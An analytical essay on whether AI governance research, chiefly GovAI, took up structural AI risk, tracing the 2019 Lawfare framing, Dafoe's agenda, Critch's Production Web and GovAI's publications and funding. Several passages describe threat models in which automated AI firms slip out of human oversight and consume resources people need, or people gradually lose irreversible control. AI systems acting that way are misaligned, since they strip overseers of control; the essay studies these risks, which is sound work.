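# Did AI governance research take up structural risk?

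## What structural risk means and how it was left to governance research

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) arises from how AI changes incentives and institutions, or from how these shape AI, and would remain even if any one actor behaved better. One example is an arms race that every government would like to slow but none dares to leave. Another is an economy in which each firm has a sound reason to replace staff with software, but together these decisions leave most people without bargaining power. Structural risk complements the older ideas of accident risk, which is harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways, and misuse risk, which is harm from a person who uses a system badly.

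Such problems could fall to either of two research communities. AI safety researchers, mostly computer scientists, try to make AI systems do what people intend. AI governance researchers study norms, institutions and policies for advanced AI, at bodies such as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at the University of Oxford, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Between roughly 2019 and 2021, several safety researchers came to regard structural risk as mainly a matter for governance research. Whether governance researchers then studied it is a factual question, but it is hard to answer because people have used the term to mean different things and nobody wrote down what governance researchers were expected to study.

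### Accident, misuse and structure

The term "structural risk" entered the field through *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), a short essay on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. Remco Zwetsloot was then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Allan Dafoe directed GovAI. They noted that analysts usually sorted AI dangers into misuse, such as deepfakes and improvised drone bombs, and accidents, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. People worried about misuse discussed reviewing research before publication and keeping powerful tools away from bad actors, while people worried about accidents worked on making systems more robust and easier for humans to inspect.

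Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that the categories of misuse and accident capture only the last step in a causal chain, the person who abused the technology or the machine that failed. Policy then focuses on that step too, through ethics guidelines, bans on obviously dangerous tools and punishment for culprits. Their counter-example is the European railway system of 1914. According to one prominent explanation of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn defensive decisions and uncertainty into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but if this explanation is right, the trains contributed to the war even though nobody misused them and they ran as designed.

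The essay also offers a test, which is whether changing one agent's behaviour would sharply reduce the danger. If it would, as when a malicious individual loses access to a tool or a careless engineer becomes careful, then "misuse" or "accident" describes the danger well enough. If the risk would stay about the same, its cause lies in the situation the agents share. Zwetsloot and Dafoe remark that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

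They then distinguish two directions of influence. In the first, AI changes the structure. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state's confidence that it could still strike back after an attack. AI, together with other new technologies, could let a rival find and track missiles, submarines and command posts that used to be safe. A state that fears losing its arsenal has a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if it wants only to defend itself. AI would then have made war more likely, even if the war itself involved no AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe see the same pattern in cyber operations, where AI may favour attackers and so push rivals to break into each other's networks early. They also apply the idea outside security. AI may bring increasing returns to scale and so favour monopolies, make machines a more attractive substitute for workers, and make personal data cheaper to collect and sell.

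In the second direction, existing structures shape how people build and use AI. The essay's example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' vehicles, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Commentators had first blamed a brittle vision system. More and better engineers might have helped, but the career and market pressures would have remained.

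In the Uber case, one engineer who insisted on leaving the brake on could have prevented the death, so on a strict reading the crash fails the 2019 test and counts as an ordinary accident. It passes only if the test is applied to the general level of risk. When many firms are under the same pressure, one scrupulous engineer changes little, because someone at another firm will switch a brake off. The test therefore applies to rates rather than single events, and much of the later confusion comes from people who overlook this.

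Zwetsloot and Dafoe, both political scientists, thought that biotechnologists could offer lessons about misuse and machine learning engineers about accidents, but that structural causes called for social scientists and historians, who study how wars or segregation can come about without anyone intending them. They complained that social scientists, with the partial exception of economists, had been slow to take an interest in AI. They also wanted more thought about collective norms and institutions, because they believed unilateral action could not address many significant risks. A legislature or regulator can change the incentives of every firm in a country at once, but no such authority exists over states. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, expected the United States to pursue autonomous weapons only if adversaries did so and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed.

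### Two strands from the beginning

Dafoe's own account in 2020 indicates that structural risk is broader than arms races, although much of the 2019 essay concerns security. Dafoe, who had published a research agenda for the field in 2018, was explaining to an audience concerned with the long-term future why AI governance deserved their support. Many of them pictured the danger as one superintelligent agent escaping control. Dafoe added two other pictures. In one, many AI systems of different kinds interact like species in an ecology. In the other, AI is a general purpose technology like electricity or the combustion engine. The combustion engine brought urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombers and climate change, and it is hard to blame any one person for them.

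Dafoe's list of routes to catastrophe goes well beyond military risks. It includes nuclear instability, shifts in the balance between attack and defence, and high-stakes races in which everyone cuts corners on safety. It also includes a decline in democracies' ability to deliberate, and a world that becomes much more unequal, undemocratic and inhospitable to human labour, with authoritarian surveillance in the extreme case. Another item is what he calls value erosion. If competitors can gain by giving up some safety, strong competition pushes them to do it, and Dafoe pointed out that the same holds for any human value that trades off against winning. He suggested that global competition may already be eroding privacy, relative equality and non-monopolistic markets.

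A critic replied that competition often improves safety, since car buyers and parents pay extra for it. The critic argued that competition causes trouble only when the harm falls on third parties, and that governments and willing consumers had done more to erode privacy than competition had. Dafoe responded by defining the mechanism more exactly. Let *p*(*x*, *y*) be one competitor's probability of winning when it invests *x* and its rival invests *y*. Competitive pressure is the slope of that function, ∂*p*/∂*x*, with the rival's investment held fixed. The function is flat in a pure lottery or for a competitor far ahead or far behind, and steep when the two are nearly even.

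Suppose a competitor with a budget *B* spends *x* for a probability *p* of winning a prize it values at *V*, and draws a benefit *u*(*B* − *x*) from the money it has left. It does best where *V* · ∂*p*/∂*x* = *u*′(*B* − *x*), that is, where a further unit of money is worth as much in the race as outside it. When the race tightens and ∂*p*/∂*x* rises, the competitor spends more on winning and less on everything else. Since any gain in one side's chances is a loss in the other's, two rivals who raise their spending together can end up with the same odds as before and less of what they gave up. The critic was right that harm to third parties makes this much worse, but the loss does not depend on such harm. Dafoe compared the race to an auction in which losers also pay, where bidders waste resources even if nobody outside the auction is hurt. The formula also does not treat safety differently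 from anything else competitors might give up, such as wages, leisure or a say in how a company runs.

Structural risk therefore had two strands from early on. In one, competition between states or companies pushes them into dangerous choices. In the other, people slowly lose economic, political or cultural influence as AI replaces their participation. Researchers later used the term "gradual disempowerment" for the hypothesis that this second strand could end in an irreversible loss of human control without a sudden AI takeover.

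The same pair of problems also appears in technical research. In 2020, Andrew Critch, at the University of California, Berkeley, and David Krueger, at the Montreal institute Mila, wrote *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a long agenda for computer scientists on how AI could lead to human extinction. Its list of "hazardous social conditions" includes unsafe development races, the economic displacement of humans and human enfeeblement. *ARCHES* arranges twenty-nine research directions by the number of people delegating work and the number of AI systems they delegate it to. The first twelve concern one person and one system, the setting of what researchers call single-single alignment, which means making one AI system do what one user or principal intends. Only the last four concern many people who rely on many systems, which is the setting where structural risk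 mostly arises.

### Who was supposed to work on it

In 2020 Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who then wrote a weekly newsletter summarising new work in the field, covered Dafoe's piece and Critch's views on ARCHES together. He had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a failure of intent alignment (systems that do not try to do what their users want) at about 10 per cent if people focused on the long-term future made no special effort to prevent it. He was inclined to give the structural problems similar weight. He also judged that the effective altruism movement, which produced much of this research, put roughly 10 to 100 times as much effort into intent alignment as into governance and multi-agent problems.

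Shah did not quite conclude that people should move from intent alignment to structural risk, even if the two problems were about equal in size and structural risk received a tenth or a hundredth of the effort. He thought a unit of work would go further on intent alignment because it looked like a single technical problem, whereas Dafoe's programme needed years of accumulated expertise in many subjects. He also expected technical ideas to be a smaller part of the answer to structural risk. Humanity had dealt with such issues in the past through governance and regulation, without much technical research, and he expected that to continue. He was unsure which area to recommend to someone with computer science skills, but he was much more inclined to recommend some branch of AI governance to generalists, and he reported that Critch agreed. This career advice is about as explicit as the division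 of labour became in those years.

Critch disagreed with Shah about the technical part. In 2021 he published a set of extinction stories without a villain. In the best known, the Production Web, companies automate their management one after another because automated firms close deals faster. The automated firms trade more and more with each other, until together they can run without input from anyone outside. Human institutions lose track of them, and the firms eventually use up resources that people need to live. Critch coined the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process like this, whose outcome doesn't depend on which company or bank takes which step. He compared it to a group of friends on the way to a restaurant, where changing the whole group's plan can be easier than persuading one friend not to go. He worried that people in the humanities and social sciences were making most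 of the discoveries about such processes, while few technical researchers both worried about extinction and understood multi-agent systems.

Paul Christiano, one of the best-known alignment researchers, doubted that the stories described a separate problem. He asked why an AI that really served a firm's shareholders would stop paying them, and why an aligned automated chief executive would not sit down with the board and explain where things were heading. He thought that good single-single alignment would basically resolve the stories. Critch replied that the board and its automated executive would begin with regular check-ins, but that these would slow the company down. The board would then drop them, knowing that each decision would fit its wishes a little less well. Every board would prefer that all of them kept the check-ins, but they would fail to agree to do so, which Critch blamed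 partly on antitrust law. He also argued against treating alignment as all or nothing, noting that one to the millionth power is still one, but 0.9999 to the millionth power is less than 10⁻⁴³. That calculation matters only if small errors compound and nobody corrects them, and much of the disagreement was about whether this would happen. Christiano thought that preserving human values in a competitive economy required giving up very little. Critch agreed about the long run but not about the early scramble, when ruthless firms could pull ahead.

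Christiano thought that the coordination problem among reasonably aligned AI systems closely resembles the one among people. He therefore considered efforts to improve coordination among existing people and institutions generally more valuable than, for example, multi-agent reinforcement learning (training several AI systems that learn while they interact) or computational social choice (algorithms for collective decisions). Critch partly agreed but answered that Christiano might be underrating technical work. He gave smart contracts on blockchains as a modest example of a technical insight that had changed how people cooperate. Their views were closer than this exchange suggests, since Critch had earlier scored research areas by how much they help existential safety and given multi-agent reinforcement learning 2 out of 10, compared with 7 for computational social choice and 8 for work on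 accountability. Critch and Krueger, who wrote ARCHES together, also disagreed with each other. Critch expected commercial incentives to take care of single-single alignment, while Krueger wrote that they would not do so well enough, soon enough.

Some safety researchers, reasoning about where their own skills would do most good, supposed that institutions would provide the remedy for structural problems. This expectation was informal. No funder or laboratory assigned structural risk to governance researchers, and Christiano's "existing humans and institutions" covers far more than the few dozen people who then worked on AI governance. The way people defined the new field reinforced the expectation. When a reader of Dafoe's 2020 piece guessed that AI governance meant all the non-technical work that AI risk requires, another participant called this close to a favourite definition, though not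 a satisfying one. Under that definition, structural risk falls to governance by default, as part of the work engineers leave undone.

Computer scientists also kept working on part of the problem. In 2020 Dafoe and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind set out open problems in cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems and people can find and keep agreements that benefit all of them. Dafoe also helped organise a workshop on the subject. Critch welcomed this as a rare meeting between people who worry about catastrophe and people who build multi-agent systems. Dafoe, the person most responsible for the idea of structural risk, therefore never treated it as a subject only for social scientists.

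In 2025, Google DeepMind turned this expectation into something closer to a written policy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company means to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence. Dafoe, by then at the company, is a co-author. The paper sorts the dangers into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It defines structural risks as harms from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented the harm. Most of the failures in ARCHES that involve many people and many systems would belong in this group. Shah and colleagues put structural risks out of scope, writing that they are a much bigger category, that each tends to need its own approach, and that the remedy often requires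 new norms or institutions that a developer is badly placed to supply. They think technical work could still help, because a method for training a model to any chosen target would let regulators demand compliance with loosely worded standards. The exclusion is reasonable for a technical paper, but it means that one of the largest AI developers was relying on others to address structural risks.

### Whether the category is too vague to neglect

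A field can be said to have neglected a topic only if the topic has boundaries. Clarke and Jess Whittlestone, who built directly on the 2019 essay, argued that structural risk has none. Their *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats the structural view primarily as a way of looking at any risk, including accidents and misuse. If somebody uses a leaked language model for mass disinformation, that is misuse, but the reputational incentives that led researchers to publish the model are structural. If every risk has a structural side, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural or how much priority "structural risk" should get. The same reasoning applies to the charge of neglect. Nearly all papers on AI policy mention incentives, so a sympathetic judge could count nearly all of them as work on structural risk, while a hostile judge could count almost none.

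They did keep two narrower groups, which follow the two directions of the 2019 essay. The first is AI risks with structural causes, such as the Uber crash or the stories in which competent, well-meaning people gradually hand control to AI systems because they cannot otherwise keep up. The second is dangers that AI helps to cause, even though the final harm need not involve it, such as nuclear war after AI has exposed hidden launch sites. Clarke later went further and wrote that sorting risks into three kinds mostly adds confusion. In Clarke's view, things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, often in combination, and it is enough to keep all three in mind.

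Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argued that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like the risk from climate change, and that this includes cases where an AI system gets out of control. To him, "accident" suggests that nobody could have known and "misuse" suggests a villain, when the likely cause is somewhat selfish people accepting a little risk to everyone for a large gain to themselves. He preferred the scale lawyers use, which runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to pure accident.

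Other safety researchers objected. John Wentworth and Steven Byrnes pointed out that people blame one another for accidents all the time; the US presidential commission on Three Mile Island used the word "accident" and assigned plenty of blame. Shah thought "structural" was the term that excused people, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong, and Krueger conceded that this was a good point. Scott Emmons asked where the word "structural" came from, since the literature he knew used "systemic" risk. Four years after the Lawfare essay, these researchers were still debating what structural risk meant. Emmons, Shah and Sebastian Farquhar, who also joined the argument, later co-wrote the 2025 Google DeepMind paper, which left structural risk out of the company's technical plan.

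Kilian's more careful taxonomy in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024) draws on research into complex systems and divides structural risks into prior structural causes, prior causes in AI systems, and harmful feedback loops between the two. The loops add something new, because the 2019 essay treats its two directions of causation mostly one at a time. Both are needed to explain how a firm automates under pressure and thereby increases the pressure on its rivals. But Kilian classifies risks by causal path, and loss of trust, shifts in power and the erosion of people's capacity to decide can appear in any of the categories. The taxonomy therefore doesn't show whether researchers studied the decline of human influence in particular.

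The critics are right about the category, and the best response is to ask about its rivalry and influence strands separately. Each has a recognisable mechanism and a recognisable loss. One can check without a theory of structure whether researchers studied arms races, or whether they studied what happens to citizens when a state no longer needs their work or their taxes. The strands overlap, since competition drives both arms races and the Production Web, so they have to be distinguished by the harm. In the rivalry strand, the harm comes from a dangerous choice, such as a first strike or the release of an unsafe system. In the influence strand, the harm is that people end up with no part in making choices, even if every choice is safe and sensible. A study of the race between the United States and China therefore does not count towards the influence strand merely because it mentions competition.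 Some of what Zwetsloot, Dafoe and Clarke called structural, such as the erosion of privacy or of trust in public information, fits neither strand neatly unless people also lose influence.

### Four tests of uptake

Even when the strands are considered separately, "took it up" can mean anything from a footnote to a treaty. Four tests show how far the field went: whether researchers name the risk, whether they analyse its mechanism, whether the work has sustained staff and funding, and whether anyone designs or tests a remedy.

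The 2019 essay *Thinking About Risks From AI* had entered the governance literature by 2022 at the latest. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a paper on the European Union's AI law, lists accident, misuse and structural risks in a single phrase and cites the essay for the third. Naming structural risk takes little effort, and this passage alone meets only the first test.

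An argument counts as analysis of a mechanism only if it sets out a chain of steps that someone could dispute. The argument about nuclear deterrence does so, because a sceptic can deny that AI will find submarines or that a frightened state will escalate. A warning that AI may "disrupt society" sets out no such steps.

The third test, sustained work, is partly meant to be fair to governance researchers. Dafoe estimated in 2020 that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of their research lay outside the papers, in trained people, credibility and contacts that would be ready when a decision came. He also thought that any detailed plan for the international control of AI, written many years in advance, was almost certain to fail. A count of publications would miss most of what he was trying to build. But if the aim is to have experts in place, one thoughtful paper on human influence with no team,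 grant or successor behind it has not achieved much by the field's own standard.

Remedies are the hardest of the four. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that a working norm requires a shared definition of the problem, agreement on what to prohibit, the technical means to monitor compliance, and the political means to punish violations. A proposal counts as a remedy here if it supplies even one of these for several actors at once. Better training for one company's model doesn't count, however useful it is, because structural risk by definition remains even when one actor behaves well. Designing a remedy is also much easier than testing one, and researchers can propose remedies for years without testing any.

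Each strand needs its own verdict because a field could meet all four tests on rivalry but only the first on influence, and a single score would hide that. AI governance research here means work by bodies that describe it as their field. An economist's model of wages after automation, or a computer scientist's experiment on bargaining between AI systems, may pass every test without showing that governance researchers took up the subject. It would show only that someone had studied the subject, though for some purposes that matters more.

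## The 2018 research agenda and the priorities that followed

Governance researchers had a founding plan in Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), though nobody had given them a brief on structural risk. Dafoe wrote it for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who put extreme risks first, and its roughly fifty pages set out the questions he thought could prove pivotal as AI advanced. Both strands of structural risk appear throughout, a year before he and Zwetsloot gave them a common name, so the document can serve as a baseline for what GovAI went on to publish.

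### What Dafoe asked

Dafoe divided the field into three clusters and compared them to the work of building a new city. Researchers on the technical landscape study what AI can do, how fast it is improving and how hard it is to make safe, much as a builder would study the price and strength of steel. Research on AI politics covers the motives of firms, governments and publics and the ways they could harm one another. Research on ideal governance is about what city these groups would all build if they could cooperate. Dafoe called ideal governance the least developed cluster, both in his document and among the people then working on AI governance.

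He named four sources of catastrophe:

- robust totalitarianism, in which lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and ubiquitous sensors move power from the public to elites and leaders;
- war between great powers, which a state might start to forestall a rival or stumble into because a crisis moves too fast for people to manage;
- superhuman AI that does not share human values, a danger Dafoe thought would be much greater if laboratories or countries were racing;
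- value erosion, the pressure on competitors to give up what they care about in order to win.

Dafoe treated all four as externalities, meaning harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. He thought building the right institutions was plausibly close to necessary and sufficient for dealing with these harms, and that without such institutions, avoiding them might take a technical miracle. A safety researcher who read this in 2019 had good reason to expect governance researchers to take on the structural problems.

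Most of the questions about human influence are in a section on domestic politics. Dafoe listed six factors that help determine whether a government is liberal and democratic: who controls wealth, and what technologies exist for surveillance, repression, persuasion, personal advice and collective action. Cheap surveillance would probably strengthen authoritarian governments, but cryptography might let the police search data for signs of crime without seeing it. AI advisers could make it easier for citizens to take part in politics, though Dafoe suspected that advisers good enough to do this would arrive only shortly before artificial general intelligence.

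In his most concrete mechanism, autonomous weapons could remove one check on dictators. Dictators have needed officers and troops to carry out repression, and those soldiers could refuse. This passes the test of analysing a mechanism, since a sceptic could argue that the dictator would then depend on technicians, who could also refuse.

Dafoe expected AI to displace middle-class jobs and to reduce the share of national income that goes to labour. Since people own capital even more unequally than they earn wages, inequality would rise. Countries might then compete to tax capital lightly, and he asked whether a global tax system could prevent this. He also cited early evidence that automation was already changing politics. In one study of 17 European countries, people in more automatable jobs showed more support for redistribution. In another, of 15 European democracies, people more exposed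 to automation gave more support to nationalist and radical-right parties.

These findings are about people who become worse off economically and respond by using their political influence. The influence strand concerns a later stage, when a government or an employer has less reason to care how those people respond. Dafoe came close to this when he asked how displacement would affect the public's demands and the legitimacy of different forms of government, but he did not answer the question.

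Value erosion received even less attention. It is one of the four catastrophes but has no heading in the table of contents, and it comes up mainly in the discussion of races, where Dafoe wrote that competitors may give up safety, transparency, accountability or democracy to gain an advantage. Only some of these losses belong to the influence strand. Skipping a safety test is dangerous but falls outside it, while suspending elections to move faster belongs there because it takes a choice away from citizens.

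In number of pages the two strands are close, with about five on domestic politics and about six on international security. They differ more in how far Dafoe took them. The subsection on how inequality affects forms of government is two sentences long and tells researchers to review an existing literature. On rivalry, he had already reached possible remedies. He conjectured that states are more likely to cooperate on AI when:

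1. they see a strong common interest in an agreement;
2. they otherwise trust each other;
3. they agree on what compliance means;
4. everyone can verify compliance quickly;
5. a state that is cheated would not lose much;
6. the temptation to cheat is small.

He judged AI to be worse than other fields on the last four, but possibly better on the first two, and hoped that technical work could make compliance easier to verify. He then described four kinds of international body, from weakest to strongest. The first would set safety standards, which he considered feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. The second would also check compliance and authorise sanctions, and the third would enforce the rules itself. The fourth would hold a monopoly on the dangerous technology, as American planners once proposed for atomic energy. He worked out these options more fully than anything he wrote about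 the loss of human influence.

A remedy for rivalry could also make the other problem worse. Dafoe acknowledged that keeping the world safe from dangerous AI might require centralised control of development or extensive surveillance of AI projects, and asked what arrangement would infringe least on people's freedom. A body strong enough to end an arms race would need safeguards against capture by a would-be dictator. Researchers therefore needed to study the two strands together, at least on questions of institutional design.

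### How researchers were to choose

Dafoe deliberately did not rank his questions. He advised researchers to weigh importance, tractability and neglect against their own skills and interests, and his simplest advice was to begin with whatever interested them most. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he similarly told people to start from their background and comparative advantage and not to search for the most neglected problem. This is sensible advice for an individual, but when a whole field follows it, coverage depends on who happens to join, and nobody is responsible for noticing which questions are left over.

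He did indicate some priorities in passing. He introduced international security as potentially the most important part of AI politics, and wrote that the domestic questions are generally less relevant if artificial general intelligence arrives within about ten years. In the expert survey he cited, the estimated chance of AI outperforming humans at every task was roughly 10 per cent within a decade and 25 per cent within two. On those odds, the domestic questions would very probably matter. But someone who expected faster progress, or who thought only the fast scenarios were worth preparing for, could take his remark as a reason to leave them aside.

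The abstract of a talk by Dafoe, in *Governing the AI Revolution*, has a similar emphasis. It singles out an international arms race among the conflicts that governments and firms would have to overcome, and it warns of a deadline that is unknown but could plausibly be near. In slides posted in June 2019, Dafoe (2019) added a fourth cluster to the original three, for turning long-term goals into concrete near-term policy. GovAI's later work fits this fourth cluster better than it fits most of the original plan.

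### What GovAI published

GovAI's *Annual Report 2020* describes a core team of 9 researchers with 21 affiliates and collaborators. Their topics that year included cooperative AI and the Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI firms to pledge a share of extreme profits to the public. Both topics bear directly on structural risk, so the centre did some work on it in its early years.

By 2023 the centre's emphasis had changed. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) highlights three works: an expert survey on 50 possible safety practices for AI laboratories, an assessment of the risks of releasing powerful models openly, and a case for regulating frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. All three are about what developers should do to keep dangerous models from causing harm, and who should make sure they do it. Such rules can have structural effects, since a standard that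 binds every firm removes the advantage of ignoring it, but the three works mostly address harms from accidents and misuse.

The full list for that period is more varied than its highlights. Eoghan Stafford asked the White House to have advanced models evaluated for potential use by autocrats. Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek wrote on market concentration, and Stephanie Bell and Korinek published "AI's Economic Peril" in the *Journal of Democracy*. The title of Guive Assadi's "Will Humanity Choose Its Future?" comes closest to Dafoe's worry about value erosion. On rivalry, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett designed a scheme for developers to pause together after a worrying safety test, and others proposed international institutions for advanced AI.

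A year later, GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) divided the work into core and emerging areas. The core areas were risk management at AI companies, regulation of frontier AI, and compute governance, which uses control over chips and data centres to monitor or limit AI development. The emerging areas were AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision), the economics of AI, technical governance and international governance. Labour displacement and relations between states, both central to the 2018 agenda, were by then among the emerging areas.

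GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists six main workstreams for 2025: risk management, threat modelling, US policy, the economics of AI, regulatory design and agent governance. The threat modelling shows how detailed the work can become once a team chooses a specific danger to study. Luca Righetti estimated what would happen if AI enabled an extra 10 per cent of people with a science degree to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza and also helped them plan an attack. In his model, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, equivalent to about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Six subject experts and five forecasters reviewed the work and reached similar median estimates, with wide uncertainty. The figures could easily be wrong, but critics can dispute each one separately.

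GovAI's research on work and wages also includes figures, but for an earlier part of the causal chain. One study found that language models alone could affect an average of 17 per cent of the tasks done by a US company's workforce, or 47 per cent if firms partly built the models into the software their staff use. A randomised trial with legal tasks found productivity gains of 34 to 140 per cent on most of them. When models could affect many of a worker's tasks, the worker can become more valuable or the employer can stop needing them. Neither study was designed to show whether displaced workers lose influence over firms or governments.

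The staffing was also thin. GovAI hired its first staff researcher on the effects of labour automation, Sam Manning, in 2023, and he is an author of every piece in the 2025 list about work, wages or sharing AI's wealth. The political half of the influence strand received even less attention. No title in the 2024 or 2025 lists mentions surveillance, repression or governments' dependence on their citizens. When the concentration of power does come up, it is often as a possible side effect of a remedy. "Visibility into AI Agents", for example, discusses what its own monitoring proposals would mean for privacy and concentrated power.

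GovAI does not list loss of human influence among the workstreams it uses to describe its own priorities. Its papers may still touch on the subject, since titles are a crude guide to content and a paper on company policy may contain a good page on political power.

The work on agents is harder to classify. Alan Chan and colleagues argued that making an AI agent obey its user does not assure others who deal with the agent that a human will be held responsible if it acts illegally. They proposed shared infrastructure outside the agent, such as protocols that tie an agent to an identified user, and ways to detect and undo harmful actions. This would address a structural problem, since no single developer could supply the infrastructure. It would protect accountability between people who use agents, but it does not address whether people keep a role as agents take over more work.

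Arms races and nuclear stability are also missing from GovAI's 2025 workstreams, even though Dafoe had called international security potentially the most important subject, so GovAI did not simply choose rivalry over human influence. Its remaining work on competition is mostly about firms. Sophie Williams and colleagues examined policies that let a company relax its safeguards because a rival has released a comparable model. GovAI also held a discussion among 10 to 15 experts on Britain's international position, including whether Britain could mediate between the United States and China. For 2026 the centre planned to expand into states' use of AI, including military use, which suggests that it saw a gap there. Other bodies had studied security in the meantime, so GovAI's record on it does not represent the whole field.

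The same plans for 2026 include a larger economics team, research on what makes workers resilient to disruption, and work on society's ability to handle harm from AI. By April 2026 GovAI was featuring an index of how well people in different occupations could adapt, as well as work on company safety policy and on an intelligence explosion, in which AI would compress years of progress into months. The economic side of the influence strand was growing, but the plans include no workstream on political or cultural influence.

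### How the field took stock of itself

Governance researchers knew that their priorities were unsettled. In *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, Michael Aird and Max Räuker (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023) described limited strategic clarity as a key bottleneck for the part of the field concerned with humanity's long-term future. In October and November 2022 they sent the survey to 229 people they had reason to think were knowledgeable, and 107 replied. They asked respondents for their "theory of victory" (the main plan by which humanity could manage transformative AI and reach lasting good outcomes) and how they would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals.

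The *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* defined an intermediate goal as more specific than a broad aim such as reducing existential accident risk, but less specific than a particular intervention. Asking people about funding such goals reveals their priorities better than asking which risks sound serious, because money spent on one goal can't be spent on another. The survey received 107 replies to 229 invitations, or about 47 per cent, and so reached a good part of a small community. But participation was by invitation, so the results show what people already in the field thought. A political theorist who might have pointed to a missing goal was unlikely to be invited.

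The ranking of the goals never became an open part of the debate. According to the page for Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, readers must request access to a summary of the results and follow the think tank's policy on sharing them. Rethink Priorities expected to approve every request. Still, a funder could use the ranking to set priorities, while an outsider who wanted to challenge those priorities in print could not freely cite it.

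A literature review is less affected by the choice of respondents than a survey is, though it reflects the tendencies of the literature. In *Advanced AI governance*, Maas (2023) sorted the field's work into research on problems, on options for dealing with them, and on concrete proposals. According to the Institute for Law & AI's summary, the section on problems starts with the technology, covering what forms advanced AI might take, how and when it might develop, and what impacts and risks would follow. Maas wanted to consolidate a scattered field and make it easier to enter, and his three divisions work well for that purpose.

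These categories are less useful for finding neglected risks because they group research by its purpose, not by the harm it addresses. Arms races and lost bargaining power can both appear under "problems", but neither has its own top-level category. To assess uptake, it would be useful to compare the lengths of the problem and proposal lists for each harm. A harm with many descriptions but few proposals would have passed the first of the four tests and failed the last.

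### Who paid

Most of GovAI's early money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving. It had given the centre nearly $3 million by July 2022, according to *Centre for the Governance of AI*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given a little more than $600,000, and Effective Altruism Funds a little more than $170,000. In 2024, GovAI expected a new commitment from Open Philanthropy to cover most of the centre's expenses for two years. Open Philanthropy also commissioned the survey on intermediate goals.

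Reliance on one funder does not show that the funder picked the topics. For its grantmaking, Open Philanthropy defined AI governance as the norms, policies, laws, processes, politics and institutions that will affect how AI turns out for society. Research on citizens' influence fits this definition easily. The foundation favoured work that seemed especially helpful for the long-term future, which would include work on an irreversible loss of human control but perhaps not on an ordinary fall in wages. It also struggled to identify intermediate goals that would clearly make a good outcome more likely, and commissioned a survey to find out. Such a funder is unlikely to demand work on a slow and poorly defined danger, but it may well fund a good proposal.

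A shortage of money is not a good explanation for the later years. GovAI spent $3.9 million in 2023 and $11.9 million in 2025, nearly double its 2024 spending. During 2025 its research team grew from 11 to 17 people, and its whole staff from about 30 to 40. With that growth, it could have started a small programme on political influence without closing anything else.

### Do the stated reasons hold up?

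GovAI mainly explains its priorities by pointing to demand from decision-makers, and much of the record supports this. A centre that wants to influence decisions has to be useful while officials are making them. In 2023 the United Kingdom held the first global AI Safety Summit, the United States issued a long executive order on AI, and the European Union was completing its AI Act. GovAI wrote that governments felt pressure to act but had few concrete proposals to choose from. In 2024 it again cited growing demand for policy-relevant research to explain its expansion into new areas.

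Demand cannot fully explain the choice of subject, because GovAI helped to create the demand that it later met. By GovAI's own account, its paper on regulating frontier AI was among the earliest thorough treatments of a question that governments took up afterwards. Testimony to the US Senate cited the paper on 26 July 2023, more than three months before the summit in November.

Policy windows also opened for subjects other than dangerous models. Korinek's written statement to a Senate forum on AI and the workforce is dated 1 November 2023, the day the British summit opened. Stafford used a general White House request for information to raise the issue of autocratic misuse. In 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan required the Department of Labor to measure AI's effects on work, and GovAI advised on how to do it. Officials were willing to hear about jobs at least, and researchers could raise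 the subject of political power in an open consultation. Policy windows therefore explain the amount of work on frontier models better than they explain the near absence of work on political influence.

A stronger reason is that some topics offer governments clear ways to act. Advanced chips come from a highly concentrated supply chain, and regulators can detect them, count them and deny access to them. Nobody can count political influence or stop it at a border in the same way. Dafoe had told researchers to prefer questions that they could tackle in isolation or reduce to matters of fact, and questions about chips and safety tests fit that description well. Researchers can't isolate the question of how much a government would still listen to citizens whose work it no longer needed, and they can't yet reduce it to a matter of fact.

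Researchers and companies created some of the practical ways they now have to act on AI risk. Company safety frameworks became one of these after developers promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish them, and GovAI then produced a rubric for grading them. Research on keeping human influence also had a possible way to act from the start. Dafoe suggested in 2018 that people might agree to share future AI wealth while they were still uncertain who would own it. Such an agreement gets harder to reach with delay, because the likely winners have less reason to agree once they know who they are. If researchers had chosen topics only for their tractability, this should have been among the first they studied. The Windfall Clause did take up the idea, but sharing money is only part of keeping influence, since a person can receive an income without having any say over who pays it.

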